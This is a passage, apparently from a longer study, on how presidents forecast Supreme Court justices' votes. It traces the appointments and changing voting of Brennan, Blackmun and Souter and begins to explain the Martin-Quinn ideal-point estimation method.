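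In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), Tennessee voters complained that the state had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although people had been moving to the cities. Frankfurter had long argued that courts should stay out of such disputes. Brennan's opinion held that federal courts could hear the complaint, but he deliberately said very little about what a fair map would look like. This helped him keep the vote of Potter Stewart, who wrote separately to stress how little the Court had decided. Two years later, Warren built on that ruling in *Reynolds v. Sims* to require districts of roughly equal population.

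*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) began with an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and contained factual errors. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Brennan wrote for a unanimous Court that a public official could win such a case only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Justices Black and Douglas wanted absolute protection for criticism of officials. Brennan's rule gave the press nearly as much protection and attracted more votes.

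In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), decided after Warren had retired, Brennan wrote for a majority of five that New York could not cut off people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing where they could answer the case against them. The opinion is clearly in keeping with his *Tune* dissent. It perhaps also reflects the interest in court reform that had impressed Brownell, since it required a welfare office to work properly for the people who depended on it, as Brennan had wanted courts to do.

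Scholars disagree about how much Brennan's charm contributed to his victories. Driver argues that people exaggerate its role, and that liberals won cases in the 1970s mainly because the median justice was more liberal than later median justices. He cites *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), in which Justice Lewis Powell's controlling opinion allowed universities to consider an applicant's race. Powell had circulated a draft with every essential argument of that opinion before the justices met to discuss the merits, though admirers credit Brennan with persuading him.

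Brennan's Catholic faith was a poor predictor of his votes. He told senators in 1957 that his oath to support the Constitution would govern his decisions, and that no obligation of his religion was superior to it. He later voted against official prayer in public schools, a decision he said gave him "quite a hard time", and he joined *Roe v. Wade* although he would not have condoned an abortion in his own family.

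### Whether ideology counted

Wermiel argues that Brennan was not a mistake by the standards Eisenhower used in 1956. Eisenhower wanted a fairly young Catholic Democrat from a state court who would keep working to reduce court delays, and he got one. Wermiel finds that officials paid "little attention" to Brennan's legal views. Epstein and colleagues agree that Eisenhower chose him to win Catholic votes, not because he thought they shared political values.

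Eisenhower seems to have picked Brennan because he met the requirements, but he probably would not have accepted anyone who did. He had told his friend Hazlett in 1954 that he wanted to keep "left-wingers" off the Court. Brownell's team read at least some of Brennan's opinions, and the remark about a "conservative Democrat" suggests what they hoped to find in them. The Virginia Quarterly Review gives Brennan's "reportedly conservative views" as one reason for the appointment. Driscoll's account is more believable. In it, Eisenhower and his aides thought they were getting a centrist or, at worst, a moderate liberal.

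Brownell probably checked Brennan's ideology only to rule out an obviously unsuitable candidate, and he did not check it very hard. He had a strong reason not to, because so few people met Eisenhower's other requirements. Brownell later said finding Brennan was "like manna from Heaven", and someone who feels that way is unlikely to look for problems. The model of presidential selection described earlier also predicts that a president who cares mostly about other things will do little checking. Eisenhower's later complaints don't prove that he cared more about ideology in 1956, since people often regret things they did not think about at the time.

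It is unclear whether Eisenhower gained anything politically by appointing Brennan. Epstein and Segal point out that nobody has established whether presidents win support from the groups they try to please with Court appointments. Eisenhower beat Stevenson by 457 electoral votes to 73 in 1956, so he would almost certainly have won without the appointment. Brennan stayed on the Court until July 1990.

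## Harry Blackmun, appointed by Nixon in 1970

Richard Nixon had a clear idea of what he wanted from Harry Blackmun, and for several years he got it. In his first term, Blackmun voted with Warren Burger, Nixon's Chief Justice, in nine of ten cases. By the time he retired in 1994, he was the Court's most liberal member, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Court's 'Right' Track* (2008). Unlike Eisenhower's vague forecasts for Warren and Brennan, Nixon's forecast for Blackmun was accurate at first but later became wrong.

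### Nixon's third choice

The seat had belonged to Abe Fortas, who resigned in May 1969 after a scandal over his finances. Nixon first chose Clement Haynsworth, an appeals judge from South Carolina. The Senate rejected him 55 to 45 after complaints about his rulings on unions and civil rights and about cases in which he had a financial interest. Nixon then chose Harrold Carswell of Florida. Reporters found a 1948 speech in which Carswell declared his belief in white supremacy, and the Senate rejected him too, 51 to 45, in April 1970.

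Nixon complained that the Senate would not accept a southern conservative, and he turned to Blackmun, a 61-year-old Minnesota Republican and former lawyer for the Mayo Clinic. Blackmun had served since 1959 on the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of midwestern states. Eisenhower had appointed him with some prodding from the retiring judge, John Sanborn, for whom Blackmun had once clerked. According to U.S. Reports, the Court's official record, Sanborn warned the Justice Department that "there might be no vacancy to fill" if politics intruded offensively on the choice of a successor.

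Attorney General John Mitchell asked William Rehnquist, a young Justice Department lawyer, to check Blackmun's Eighth Circuit record. Rehnquist found Blackmun professionally respectable and reliably conservative, according to *Change and Continuity on the Supreme Court* by Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the New York Times and wrote a book from Blackmun's private papers. Nixon announced the choice within a week of Carswell's defeat, and the Senate confirmed Blackmun 94 to 0.

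Blackmun's Eighth Circuit record contained one warning, his 1968 opinion in *Maxwell v. Bishop*. The opinion upheld an Arkansas death sentence, but Blackmun wrote in it that he was not personally convinced that capital punishment was right. A president who wanted conservative votes had no reason to worry about this in 1970, because Blackmun had upheld the sentence anyway.

Blackmun himself later suggested that his years as an appeals judge had told people little about his views on the Constitution. In another essay called *Change and Continuity on the Supreme Court*, Strum (2000) summarises three conversations she had with him in 1993. He said that constitutional cases were rarer on the Eighth Circuit, and that he had felt no need to develop a constitutional philosophy there because the judges knew the Supreme Court would correct them. He recalled a case about pupils whose school had suspended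 them for wearing black armbands in protest at the Vietnam War. A colleague switched his vote to produce a four-four tie and "let those jokers in Washington straighten this out".

### The Minnesota Twins

Blackmun and Burger had been friends since they were five, and Blackmun was best man at Burger's wedding in 1933. When Nixon made Burger Chief Justice in 1969, Blackmun told Burger, "my support is yours for the asking at all times", according to The American Prospect's *Becoming Justice Blackmun*, a review of Greenhouse's book. Journalists called the pair the Minnesota Twins, after the baseball team. Some people less kindly called the new justice "Hip Pocket Harry".

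Blackmun's own prediction about Burger was mostly wrong, though he had known Burger for more than fifty years. In 1969 he told FBI agents who were checking Burger's background that Burger's politics were in the liberal tradition and that they shouldn't assume his attitude would be the opposite of Warren's.

Newspapers expected Blackmun to be a moderate conservative. Epstein and colleagues use a regression across all the justices they study to convert editorial scores into expected ideal points. Blackmun's expected ideal point is 1.69, with a 95 percent interval from 1.05 to 2.33. His first-term votes give an estimate of 1.86, very close to the forecast. Rehnquist, who joined the Court in 1972, was far more conservative, at 4.22 in 1975.

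His early opinions also fit the forecast. In 1971 he dissented when the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Kras* (1973) he wrote for a five-justice majority that the government could charge a $50 bankruptcy filing fee to a man who said he was too poor to pay it. Kras could have paid $1.28 a week, which Blackmun compared with the price of a movie or a pack or two of cigarettes. Thurgood Marshall replied that the desperately poor almost never go to the movies. Blackmun later sent the dissenters a letter in which a government lawyer wrote that Kras had paid in full.

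Even in *Roe v. Wade*, which he wrote in the same month, Blackmun voted with most of Nixon's other appointees. Burger and Lewis Powell joined his opinion, and Rehnquist was the only one of Nixon's four appointees to dissent.

Four years later Blackmun wrote very differently about the poor in his dissent from *Beal v. Doe* (1977), which held that federal law did not require states to pay for poor women's abortions that doctors did not consider medically necessary. He protested that there was "another world 'out there'" that his colleagues ignored or were afraid to recognise. But the two cases raised different questions, and Greenhouse thinks he probably would not have taken up the cause of poor women so passionately if the subject had not been abortion. Cases decided years apart on nearly the same legal question are better evidence that a justice has changed.

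### The death penalty, 1972 to 1994

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) the Court struck down every death penalty law in the country by five votes to four, largely because the laws gave juries no guidance about whom to spare. All four of Nixon's appointees dissented. Blackmun wrote that he yielded to no one in his "distaste, antipathy, and, indeed, abhorrence" for the death penalty and that he doubted it served any useful purpose. But he found nothing in the Constitution that forbade it, and he thought judges should not let their own preferences decide such cases.

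States then wrote new laws that set out what juries should consider. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court upheld Georgia's version, and Blackmun agreed in one sentence that cited his *Furman* dissent. On the same day he voted to uphold North Carolina's law, which made death sentences mandatory for first-degree murder, but the majority struck it down.

In February 1994 the Court declined to hear the appeal of Bruce Callins, a Texas death row prisoner, and Blackmun dissented alone. He wrote in *Callins v. Collins* that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". The Court had asked states to make death sentences consistent and also to let juries show mercy in individual cases, and after more than twenty years he had concluded that no procedure could do both.

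A change in the cases cannot explain this. The laws he would have upheld in 1972 let juries decide as they liked, whereas the Texas law gave them some direction. A justice with fixed views who accepted the older laws should have found the newer one easier to accept. Ruger (2005) finds in *Justice Harry Blackmun and the Phenomenon of Judicial Preference Change* that in his first decade Blackmun sided with prisoners facing execution less than half the time, and less often than the Court as a whole. In his second decade he supported them reliably, while the Court became less sympathetic.

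Epstein and colleagues try to date the change by estimating a "cut point" for each case, the position on the left-right line at which a justice is equally likely to vote either way. By 1976, they calculate, Blackmun would more likely than not have joined the *Furman* majority, and after 1985 he would probably have voted to strike down the *Gregg* laws. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with *Gregg*, in which he still stood by his *Furman* dissent in July 1976. The estimates draw on his votes on every subject, so they can only roughly date his change of mind about executions.

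Ruger doubts that Blackmun's feelings about the death penalty changed at all. Blackmun's later opinions suggest that he was sincere in 1972, and not just protecting his reputation, when he wrote that he hated the death penalty but voted to uphold it. Ruger thinks he changed his mind about how far the law prevented a judge from acting on such feelings. Nixon had been relying, probably without knowing it, on Blackmun's earlier belief that the law restrained him.

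### Federal power over state employers

The second pair of cases was about whether Congress could make states and cities follow federal rules on wages and hours. In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could not do so where states were carrying out their traditional functions. Blackmun cast the fifth vote. In a short concurring opinion, he worried about the ruling's possible effects and suggested he might vote differently in a case about, for example, environmental protection.

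*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) concerned whether federal overtime rules covered a city's transit workers. Blackmun switched sides and wrote the opinion overruling *National League of Cities*, again for a majority of five. He explained that lower courts had failed to work out which government functions were traditional. They had protected running a highway authority, for instance, but not regulating traffic on public roads. He later said he had come to see the test as "unworkable".

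Blackmun's switch between the 1976 and 1985 cases reversed the law. The seven other justices who heard both cases voted the same way each time, and Sandra Day O'Connor, the only new justice, took the same side in 1985 that her predecessor, Potter Stewart, had taken in 1976.

His outlook may have changed less than his vote. His 1976 opinion was already hesitant, and he said he switched because the rule had failed in practice over nine years. He gave up on the death penalty for a similar reason. But Burger, Powell and Rehnquist had watched the same nine years of lower-court decisions and still wanted to keep the rule, so experience alone cannot explain his vote.

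### Whether Blackmun or the Court moved

In 1983 Blackmun told a reporter, "I don't believe I'm any more liberal, as such, now than I was before." He said he had always been more liberal than Burger, and he described a Court shifting around him. With Stewart there, he counted two justices on each wing and five in the centre, including himself. After O'Connor arrived in 1981, he counted three conservatives and four in the centre, and saw it as his job "to keep the Court in balance". By 1993 he thought the Court was conservative.

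On other occasions Blackmun talked about justices changing. At his 1970 confirmation hearing he told senators that justices were human and "I suppose attitudes change as we go along". In a 1992 speech he said that a new justice's constitutional philosophy was probably not fully developed, and that he would be disappointed in one who "didn't grow and develop down there".

Some of the evidence supports the first account. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush moved the Court to the right. Brennan retired in 1990 and Marshall in 1991, and a justice whose views had not changed would have looked more liberal after they left. David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues more generally in ABA Journal's *New Theories of Evolution* that justices only seem to change, because new issues replace the ones the president cared about. This could apply to abortion, but the death penalty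 was the kind of law-and-order question on which Nixon wanted conservative votes.

The timing counts heavily against Blackmun's version. Ruger shows that Blackmun agreed with Burger in 90 percent of argued cases in his first term and in fewer than 60 percent by 1981, before Reagan's first appointee had taken part in many decisions. Only one other seat had changed hands since January 1972. Blackmun voted with Brennan and Marshall almost 80 percent of the time by 1981 and more than 95 percent by the late 1980s. In closely divided cases, he sided with Burger 87.5 percent of the time in his first five years, 45.5 percent in the next five and 32.4 percent in the last five they served together. Over the same periods, his agreement with Brennan in such cases rose from 13 percent to 54.5 percent and then 70.6 percent.

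An earlier study that Ruger cites, by Epstein and a different group of colleagues, found that in civil liberties cases Blackmun's shift pulled the whole Court to the left during the 1970s. For that decade, the finding is nearly the opposite of what he claimed. His wish to keep the Court in balance may help explain some of his later votes, but if he voted further left because his colleagues had moved right, he still changed how he voted.

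### *Roe* and the break with Burger

Greenhouse argues that *Roe* transformed Blackmun, largely by accident, because Burger could have assigned the opinion to someone else. *Roe* was mainly about the freedom of doctors, whom Blackmun had once represented as a lawyer, and he was not a crusader for women's rights in 1973. Later that year, preparing for a case about schools that forced pregnant teachers to take unpaid leave, he wrote "Not sex related" at the top of a memo to himself. In it he compared the policy to an army rule against beards, which treats some men differently from other men.

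The public held him personally responsible for *Roe*. He received death threats and tens of thousands of hostile letters, which he kept, and pickets followed him for the rest of his career. Women's groups treated him as a hero. At first he insisted that the opinion belonged to the Court and not to him, but in time he began defending it. Greenhouse thinks this made him more receptive to other claims, including those of women who had suffered discrimination and prisoners with incompetent lawyers. By 1986 he was describing abortion as a decision basic to a woman's "individual dignity and autonomy". In 1992, when Chief Justice Rehnquist circulated a draft upholding all of Pennsylvania's abortion restrictions, Blackmun wrote "Wow! Pretty extreme!" in the margin, according to an excerpt from Greenhouse's *Becoming Justice Blackmun* (2005).

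Blackmun's friendship with Burger was meanwhile deteriorating. "CJ picks on me at conference," he noted in 1985, in a line quoted in The Week's *Becoming Justice Blackmun*. Some scholars think he moved left partly because he resented being called Burger's twin. But his changing views also hurt the friendship. Horowitz (2005), in a review of Greenhouse's book, writes that Blackmun's diary shows the friendship decaying both because he had grown away from Burger's conservative views and because he despised the way Burger ran the Court. The personal quarrel was also larger than the ideological one. Epstein and colleagues find that for most of Blackmun and Burger's years together on the Court, Blackmun's estimated ideology was closer to Burger's than Rehnquist's was.

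*Roe* does not fully explain Blackmun's change. It has no obvious connection with his vote on overtime pay for transit workers, and in the two years after the decision he still voted with Burger in most close cases. Greenhouse accepts that nobody can know how Blackmun would have turned out if Burger had given the case to another justice. She also thinks his temperament mattered, since he brooded over criticism in a way that is hard to imagine of Brennan. Thorough vetting in 1970 might have revealed that trait, but nobody could have known then that he would write *Roe*.

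## David Souter, appointed by George H. W. Bush in 1990

William Brennan resigned on the evening of Friday, July 20, 1990, after a minor stroke. By Monday afternoon President George H. W. Bush had chosen David Souter, a 50-year-old judge from New Hampshire, to replace him. Bush had met Souter for the first time that day. Souter had said almost nothing in public about the questions that divided the Court, and Bush's advisers counted this in his favour. His silence helped him in the Senate, but it also gave Bush little basis for predicting how he would vote.

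### Souter or Jones

Bush and his advisers wanted to avoid another fight like the one over Robert Bork, an appeals judge whom Ronald Reagan had nominated in 1987 and the Senate had rejected. Bork thought judges should follow the intentions of the people who made the law, and he told senators he was not offering anyone hope that he would find a constitutional right to abortion. In a 2000 interview excerpted in the Miller Center's *How David Souter was appointed to the Supreme Court*, Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, recalled that the president hoped to make a difference to the Court but did not want a contentious hearing for his first nominee.

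Bush chose Souter in 68 hours, but he told reporters at the announcement that he had been discussing possible nominees with Attorney General Dick Thornburgh and White House counsel Boyden Gray since his first weeks in office (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). He added that Reagan's administration had considered Souter in 1987, before choosing Anthony Kennedy.

By Sunday there were four candidates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *And Then There Were 2 and Finally 1--Souter* (1990), which relies mostly on unnamed officials, Bush quickly dropped two of them that night. They were Laurence Silberman, whose temper had worried officials, and Kenneth Starr, who had signed a government brief urging the Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. That left Souter and Edith Jones, an appeals judge from Texas.

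Bush then assigned Vice President Dan Quayle and Sununu to argue for Jones, and Thornburgh and Gray to argue for Souter. Sununu was fond of Souter, whom he had appointed to New Hampshire's highest court when he was governor, while some of Gray's staff strongly preferred Jones.

Jones had no clear statement on abortion in her file, but nobody doubted that she was conservative. She often spoke to the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers, and some of her judicial opinions had a conservative tone. Quayle and Sununu argued that naming her would be a strong, "in your face" appointment. Thornburgh and Gray answered that there would be a better time for one, since the hearings would fall just before the midterm elections and Bush would probably have another seat to fill. He did, a year later, and chose Clarence Thomas, whom the Senate confirmed by only 52 to 48.

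On Monday Bush talked to Souter for 45 minutes and then to Jones. He had crossed two questions off his aides' list because he thought they came too close to asking about specific issues. After the interviews he looked over his six pages of handwritten notes on the two candidates. He had written that Souter was scholarly and well educated, had a good record in lower courts and had been recommended by legal authorities. None of these remarks, which an official passed on to the newspaper, concerned how Souter would vote.

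When Bush announced the nomination, a reporter asked whether he had told his advisers to find "Trojan Horse candidates" with no extensive writings on abortion, and he said no. But officials told the press that Souter's lack of a "paper trail" had mattered even more than his intellect. After the Senate confirmed him, an aide told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that Souter's views were "fuzzed up". Sununu recalled that before the decision, Gray's deputy, Lee Liberman, had found no public positions by Souter on the contentious issues, and Gray had called this a plus because senators would have nothing to attack.

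The model of presidential selection described earlier treats uncertainty about a nominee only as a disadvantage to the president. For Bush it also had a benefit, because the senators who might have opposed Souter were uncertain too. Such a nominee is easier to confirm, but his votes are harder to predict unless the president has information the senators lack. Sununu thought he had such information about Souter.

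### What Souter's friends said

Senator Warren Rudman of New Hampshire was probably Souter's closest friend. He and Sununu had promoted Souter for the Court since Bork's defeat, according to a newspaper article in the hearing record. Rudman said the nomination was like "having your younger brother put on the court". When Gray summoned Souter to Washington, Rudman drove him to the airport and lent him cash. Rudman also telephoned Sununu constantly to say how conservative Souter was.

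Sununu made his own inquiries. He called Meldrim Thomson, a very conservative former governor under whom Souter had been New Hampshire's attorney general, and Thomson was sure that Souter would be right on abortion and presidential power. He also called Stephen Thayer, a conservative whom Sununu had appointed to the state supreme court. Thayer said he and Souter had eaten lunch together most working days for years and talked about judicial philosophy all the time, and that Souter was "absolutely right on every issue", including abortion. Sununu says he repeated this to Bush at the final meeting.

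Bush, however, told reporters that Sununu had not given him a reading of Souter's views on controversial issues, and that there had been "almost a certain recusal" by Sununu. But in the Los Angeles Times account, Sununu argued for Jones in front of the president, so the recusal looks very partial. If Sununu's memory of the meeting is right, Bush had a second-hand forecast about abortion when he chose Souter.

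Sununu's memory isn't always reliable. In 2000 he said that Souter had voted for "the right to life position" in a Pennsylvania case early in his tenure and never did so again. But in the Pennsylvania case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), Souter helped save *Roe*. Sununu may have been thinking of *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which Souter's vote helped uphold a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded clinics.

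In 2023 Sununu told WNYC Studios' *No More Souters* that he had asked Souter directly about *Roe*, and that Souter had called abortion "an abomination" before declining to say more. Sununu did not mention this in the published part of his 2000 interview, where he relied on Thomson and Thayer. Even if Souter said it, he was not promising a vote. Justices sometimes vote against their personal views, as Blackmun did in 1972 when he voted to uphold the death penalty despite hating it.

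Justice Department lawyer Michael Luttig opposed Souter more strongly than anyone else in the administration, according to *Jan Crawford Greenburg* (2010), a blog post on that journalist's account of the nomination. He warned Thornburgh and Gray that he could not say what sort of justice Souter would be. Souter's record contained nothing on federal law, he said, and they were drawing very specific conclusions from very ordinary state cases. But Sununu told Bush that with Souter there was "no pretense, no surprises".

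Sununu then had to persuade conservative activists, who had pushed for Jones, and told them that Souter would be a "home run". The people who had vouched for Souter were mostly his friends and patrons, and they had seen him deal with New Hampshire's problems. Thayer had the best evidence, because he had spent years listening to Souter talk about the law. But judges talking over lunch don't have a case to decide, and they may be inclined to agree with a colleague.

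### The New Hampshire record

Souter had been a judge for about twelve years, nearly all of them on state courts. Bush had moved him to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England, less than three months before nominating him to the Supreme Court. Peter Rubin, a former Souter clerk, thinks Souter had heard arguments there on only one day, and the Bangor Daily News reported that he had not yet written an opinion.

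Conservatives who looked at Souter's state record found things to like. When Sununu was governor, state employees threatened to strike, and his attorney general got Souter, then a trial judge, into court at about one in the morning. Souter forbade the strike and ordered the union's officers to telephone all of the roughly 10,000 employees and give him a record of the calls before nine o'clock. According to Sununu, no employee missed a minute of work. On the state supreme court, Souter ruled against Sununu in a tax case, but Sununu thought the ruling was correct and took it as further evidence that Souter read the law strictly.

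The closest Souter came to the subject of abortion was a "wrongful birth" case, which allowed parents to sue a doctor for failing to give them information that might have led them to end a pregnancy. Anti-abortion activists generally disliked such rulings. Souter worried that doctors who opposed abortion would have to counsel patients about it. His concern was for the doctors' consciences and gave no indication of whether he thought women had a constitutional right to abortion, though an abortion opponent might have found it encouraging.

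Liberals who read the same record were alarmed. Pollitt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, warned senators in a statement, "What we saw we may not get." He called Souter a "stealth" candidate whose work as a prosecutor and judge revealed a "darker side."

Gordon Tiffany, who had also been New Hampshire's attorney general, gave the Bangor paper a more useful description of Souter in July 1990. He said Souter's philosophy was hard to classify and that whether a result was liberal or conservative was "not the issue in his mind". Tiffany thought Souter cared about what the Constitution's framers had intended. Bush might have welcomed this, since he kept telling reporters that he wanted someone who would interpret the Constitution and "not legislate from the Federal bench".

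### Three days before the Senate

Souter testified for three days in September. In his opening statement he talked about growing up in a small town and about the people he had represented as a lawyer, including a woman trying to get her children back. He said he had learned that whatever a court is doing, "some human being is going to be affected".

Souter disagreed with Bork in his first answer. Bork had argued that the Supreme Court had no authority to strike down bans on contraceptives because the Constitution does not mention privacy. Souter said that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects a right to privacy and that he considered the privacy of married couples fundamental (Los Angeles Times, 1990). He would not discuss *Roe* and said he had not made up his mind about it.

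Souter spoke warmly of Brennan, whose seat he was filling. Bush had praised Brennan too, saying when he announced his choice that he had looked for the same "strength of intellect" in a successor. Souter also said his approach to privacy was close to that of the second Justice John Marshall Harlan, Eisenhower's conservative appointee. Harlan believed that judges could protect liberties the Constitution does not list, as long as they stayed close to the country's traditions. Souter frustrated Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, by telling him that "courts must accept their own responsibility for making a just society", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *The New Ninth Justice*.

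Senators of both parties thought Souter had testified splendidly but had no idea how he would rule on the most divisive questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Souter Ends Testimony--Confirmation Likely* (1990). Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, told him, "Many of us aren't sure what you are going to do."

Many opponents of abortion assumed that Souter was skilfully hiding his real view behind a show of moderation and would vote their way when the time came. Abortion-rights groups feared the same thing and put up posters saying "Stop Souter or Women Will Die". Time's *David Souter; Supreme Confidence* noted fears that he could swing the Court to the right for the next quarter-century. Groups that testified against him included the National Lawyers Guild, the gay rights organisation Lambda Legal and Supreme Court Watch. *Testimony of Christopher F.D. Ryder on Behalf of Supreme Court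 Watch* (1990) sets out the last group's case.

Newspaper editors agreed with the activists that Souter was conservative. Epstein and colleagues find that the editors rated him more conservative than they had rated Kennedy or Sandra Day O'Connor at their nominations.

Senator Edward Kennedy said that Souter's record raised "troubling questions" about his commitment to individual rights, remarks that National Review's *This Day in Liberal Judicial Activism—July 25* later mocked. Kennedy was one of nine Democrats who voted against Souter. The Senate confirmed Souter 90 to 9 on October 2, according to Education Week (1990).

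Anyone who took Souter's testimony at face value would have predicted his early votes better than the activists did. Rubin says that all of it was truthful. But justices who voted very differently have given similar testimony. In 1991 Clarence Thomas also told senators that he had not decided about *Roe*, and in 1992 he voted to overturn it. Souter's remarks about privacy, Harlan and the responsibility of courts revealed more than his refusal to discuss *Roe*.

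### From the middle of the Court to its left

In his first term Souter voted much more like O'Connor and Kennedy than like the liberals Blackmun, Marshall and John Paul Stevens. Besides his vote in *Rust*, he wrote an opinion supporting a state's ban on nude dancing. Epstein and colleagues report that he was the justice most likely to have been the median in that term (probability .48) and the next (.34). These figures are good evidence that he was near the middle, but because both are below one half, they are weaker evidence that he was the median.

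He seems to have found the year overwhelming. That summer he wrote to Blackmun that he wanted to be alone as much as possible to "come to terms in my own heart" with what had been happening to him. The two had become friends, and Blackmun once called him the only normal person on the Court.

In June 1992 Souter disappointed conservatives twice within a few days. In *Lee v. Weisman* the Court ruled 5–4 that a public school could not have a clergyman lead prayers at its graduation. Souter joined the majority and wrote a separate opinion arguing from the history of the First Amendment that the government may not favour religion in general over non-belief.

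The other case was *Casey*, a challenge to a Pennsylvania law that required a woman seeking an abortion to give informed consent after receiving certain information, wait 24 hours and, if married, notify her husband. Many people believed that five justices, including Souter, would vote to overrule *Roe*. Instead he wrote a joint opinion with O'Connor and Kennedy, both Reagan appointees, that kept a woman's right to end a pregnancy before the fetus could survive outside the womb. The vote on that point was 5–4.

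Souter wrote the joint opinion's section on precedent. The three justices considered whether *Roe*'s central rule had proved unworkable, whether people had come to rely on it, whether later decisions had left it behind, and whether the facts it rested on had changed. They concluded that even if *Roe* had been wrong, overturning it would do more damage than keeping it, because people would think the Court had given in to political pressure. They quoted Harlan at length on privacy. O'Connor announced that some of them found abortion morally offensive but that they could not impose their own moral code.

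In *Casey*, the three justices gave states more room to regulate abortion than *Roe* had. They upheld the waiting period but struck down the rule about husbands, while Blackmun would have struck down both. Still, Bush's administration had asked the Court to permit graduation prayers and to rule that abortion was not a fundamental right, and Souter had voted against it both times.

He then moved left in nearly every term, according to Epstein and colleagues, who call him "the new Blackmun". By 2005 he was closer to Stevens, the Court's most liberal member, than to Kennedy at its centre. In the 2004 term he supported the people bringing civil rights claims in ten of twelve cases. Stevens supported them in eleven, and Chief Justice Rehnquist in three of the nine he took part in. Twelve cases are too few to say much about the gap between Souter and Stevens, but the civil rights groups that testified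 against Souter in 1990 had clearly been wrong about him.

Souter also dissented in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), in which five justices stopped Florida's recount and so made George W. Bush, the son of the president who had appointed Souter, the next president. Souter retired in 2009, and Barack Obama, a Democrat, chose Sonia Sotomayor to replace him. By then "No more Souters" had long been a Republican slogan.

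### Misread, changed or overtaken

Wermiel, in *SCOTUS for law students* (2018), reports that Souter's admirers think Bush got what he had asked for. They describe Souter as a traditional conservative who respected precedent, deferred to Congress and read the Constitution in light of its history and earlier rulings. Reagan's allies wanted a justice who would overturn decisions they thought were wrong. Bush's phrase about "interpreting, not making the law" could describe either kind of judge, so conservatives who heard it could believe they were getting the kind they wanted.

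Souter's clerks say much the same. Rubin calls him a moderate conservative of a kind that used to be common among Republicans. Heather Gerken, who was dean of Yale Law School when WNYC Studios interviewed her in 2023, says he worked step by step from earlier cases and distrusted grand theories. Souter disliked publicity and asked his clerks not to help a biographer, so the few who do talk have strongly influenced how people see him. A week after he died on May 8, 2025, the National Constitution Center's *The Legacy of Justice Souter* (2025) also featured two former clerks discussing his life. Clerks know how a justice works better than almost anyone, but they tend to admire him, and Souter's clerks met him after he left New Hampshire, so they cannot easily say whether he had changed.

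Respect for precedent does not explain all of Souter's votes. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), he joined a majority that pleased conservatives by overruling two recent decisions that limited what juries in death penalty cases could hear about the victim. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), he joined a majority that pleased liberals by overruling a 1986 decision and striking down laws against sodomy. A judge can respect precedent and still think some cases should be overruled, but Souter's view of which ones seems to have changed between 1991 and 2003.

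Sununu has offered two conflicting explanations. In 2000 he said that candidates shape their philosophies to suit the presidents who might appoint them, and that once they have life tenure "the chameleon changes". In 2023 he said he felt betrayed and believed Souter had planned to deceive the White House all along. Such a plan seems unlikely, because Souter told senators on national television that he disagreed with Bork about privacy, then cast several conservative votes when he no longer needed anyone's approval.

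Souter's apparent move left can't be explained entirely by the Court moving right around him. Thomas replaced Marshall in 1991, which made the Court more conservative. But the same nine justices served together from 1994 to 2005, and Epstein and colleagues found that Souter kept moving left during those years, so new colleagues can't account for that part of the change. O'Connor had also moved left, as had Rehnquist since becoming Chief Justice.

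Changes in the cases are a more likely explanation for Souter's growing agreement with the liberals. In the 1990s the Court's conservatives began to limit Congress's power over the states and to loosen the separation of church and state, and Souter resisted both. A judge who only wanted to keep the law as he had found it would have voted with the liberals more often as conservatives challenged more of it. Epstein and colleagues try to allow for changes in the cases, but a single left-right scale can make an attachment to settled law look like liberalism when most of the settled law under attack is liberal.

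Conservatives turned on Souter in the summer of 1992, less than two years after he joined the Court, when he was still close to its middle, so his later movement cannot explain their initial disappointment. Luttig's objection explains it better, because the White House had inferred his position on *Roe* from state cases and the word of his friends.

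## How much justices' voting changes over a career

Warren, Brennan, Blackmun and Souter are well known because they disappointed people, so their careers can't show how often justices change. Political scientists have tried to find out by studying every long-serving justice, including the many who never surprised anyone. Comparing a justice's votes over time is difficult because the justices decide different cases every year.

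### Why counting votes is not enough

The obvious way to measure change is to calculate the percentage of a justice's votes that were liberal in each term, the Court's working year, which begins in October. The political scientist S. Sidney Ulmer did this for Hugo Black and William Douglas, two of Franklin Roosevelt's appointees. According to Epstein and colleagues, he found that both began as relative moderates and grew more willing to support people who claimed that the government had violated their rights. That support fell again in their last years, a little for Douglas and much more for Black. In 1998 Epstein and a different group of colleagues studied sixteen justices who had served at least ten terms. Nine had changed how they voted in civil liberties cases, while seven, including Brennan, had not.

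But a justice's voting percentages depend on the cases as well as the justice's views. Imagine a justice who upholds every police search of a home with a warrant and rejects every search without one. In her first term, nine of the ten search cases involve no warrant, so she votes for the defendant 90 percent of the time. In her second term, nine of the ten involve a warrant, and the figure drops to 10 percent. The percentages would suggest that she had moved sharply to the right, although her views had not changed. The 1998 study used a technique meant to adjust for changes in the cases, but the technique assumed that each justice's preferences were stable, which was the question at issue.

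### How the Martin-Quinn method works

Earlier researchers had mostly given each justice one fixed position, and Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn pointed out that the resulting conclusions were suspect if justices' preferences changed. Their solution, published in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation* (2002), uses only the votes to estimate the positions of the justices and cases together.

The method starts by modeling each case as a choice between keeping a lower court's ruling and replacing it. Each outcome has a position on the left-right line, and each justice prefers the one closer to his or her ideal point. The point halfway between the outcomes is the case's cut point. Justices to the right of it will probably vote for the conservative outcome, and those to the left for the liberal one.

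Justices are not perfectly consistent, so Martin and Quinn work with probabilities. In simplified form, the chance that a justice casts a conservative vote is

Φ[*b*(*θ* − *c*)]

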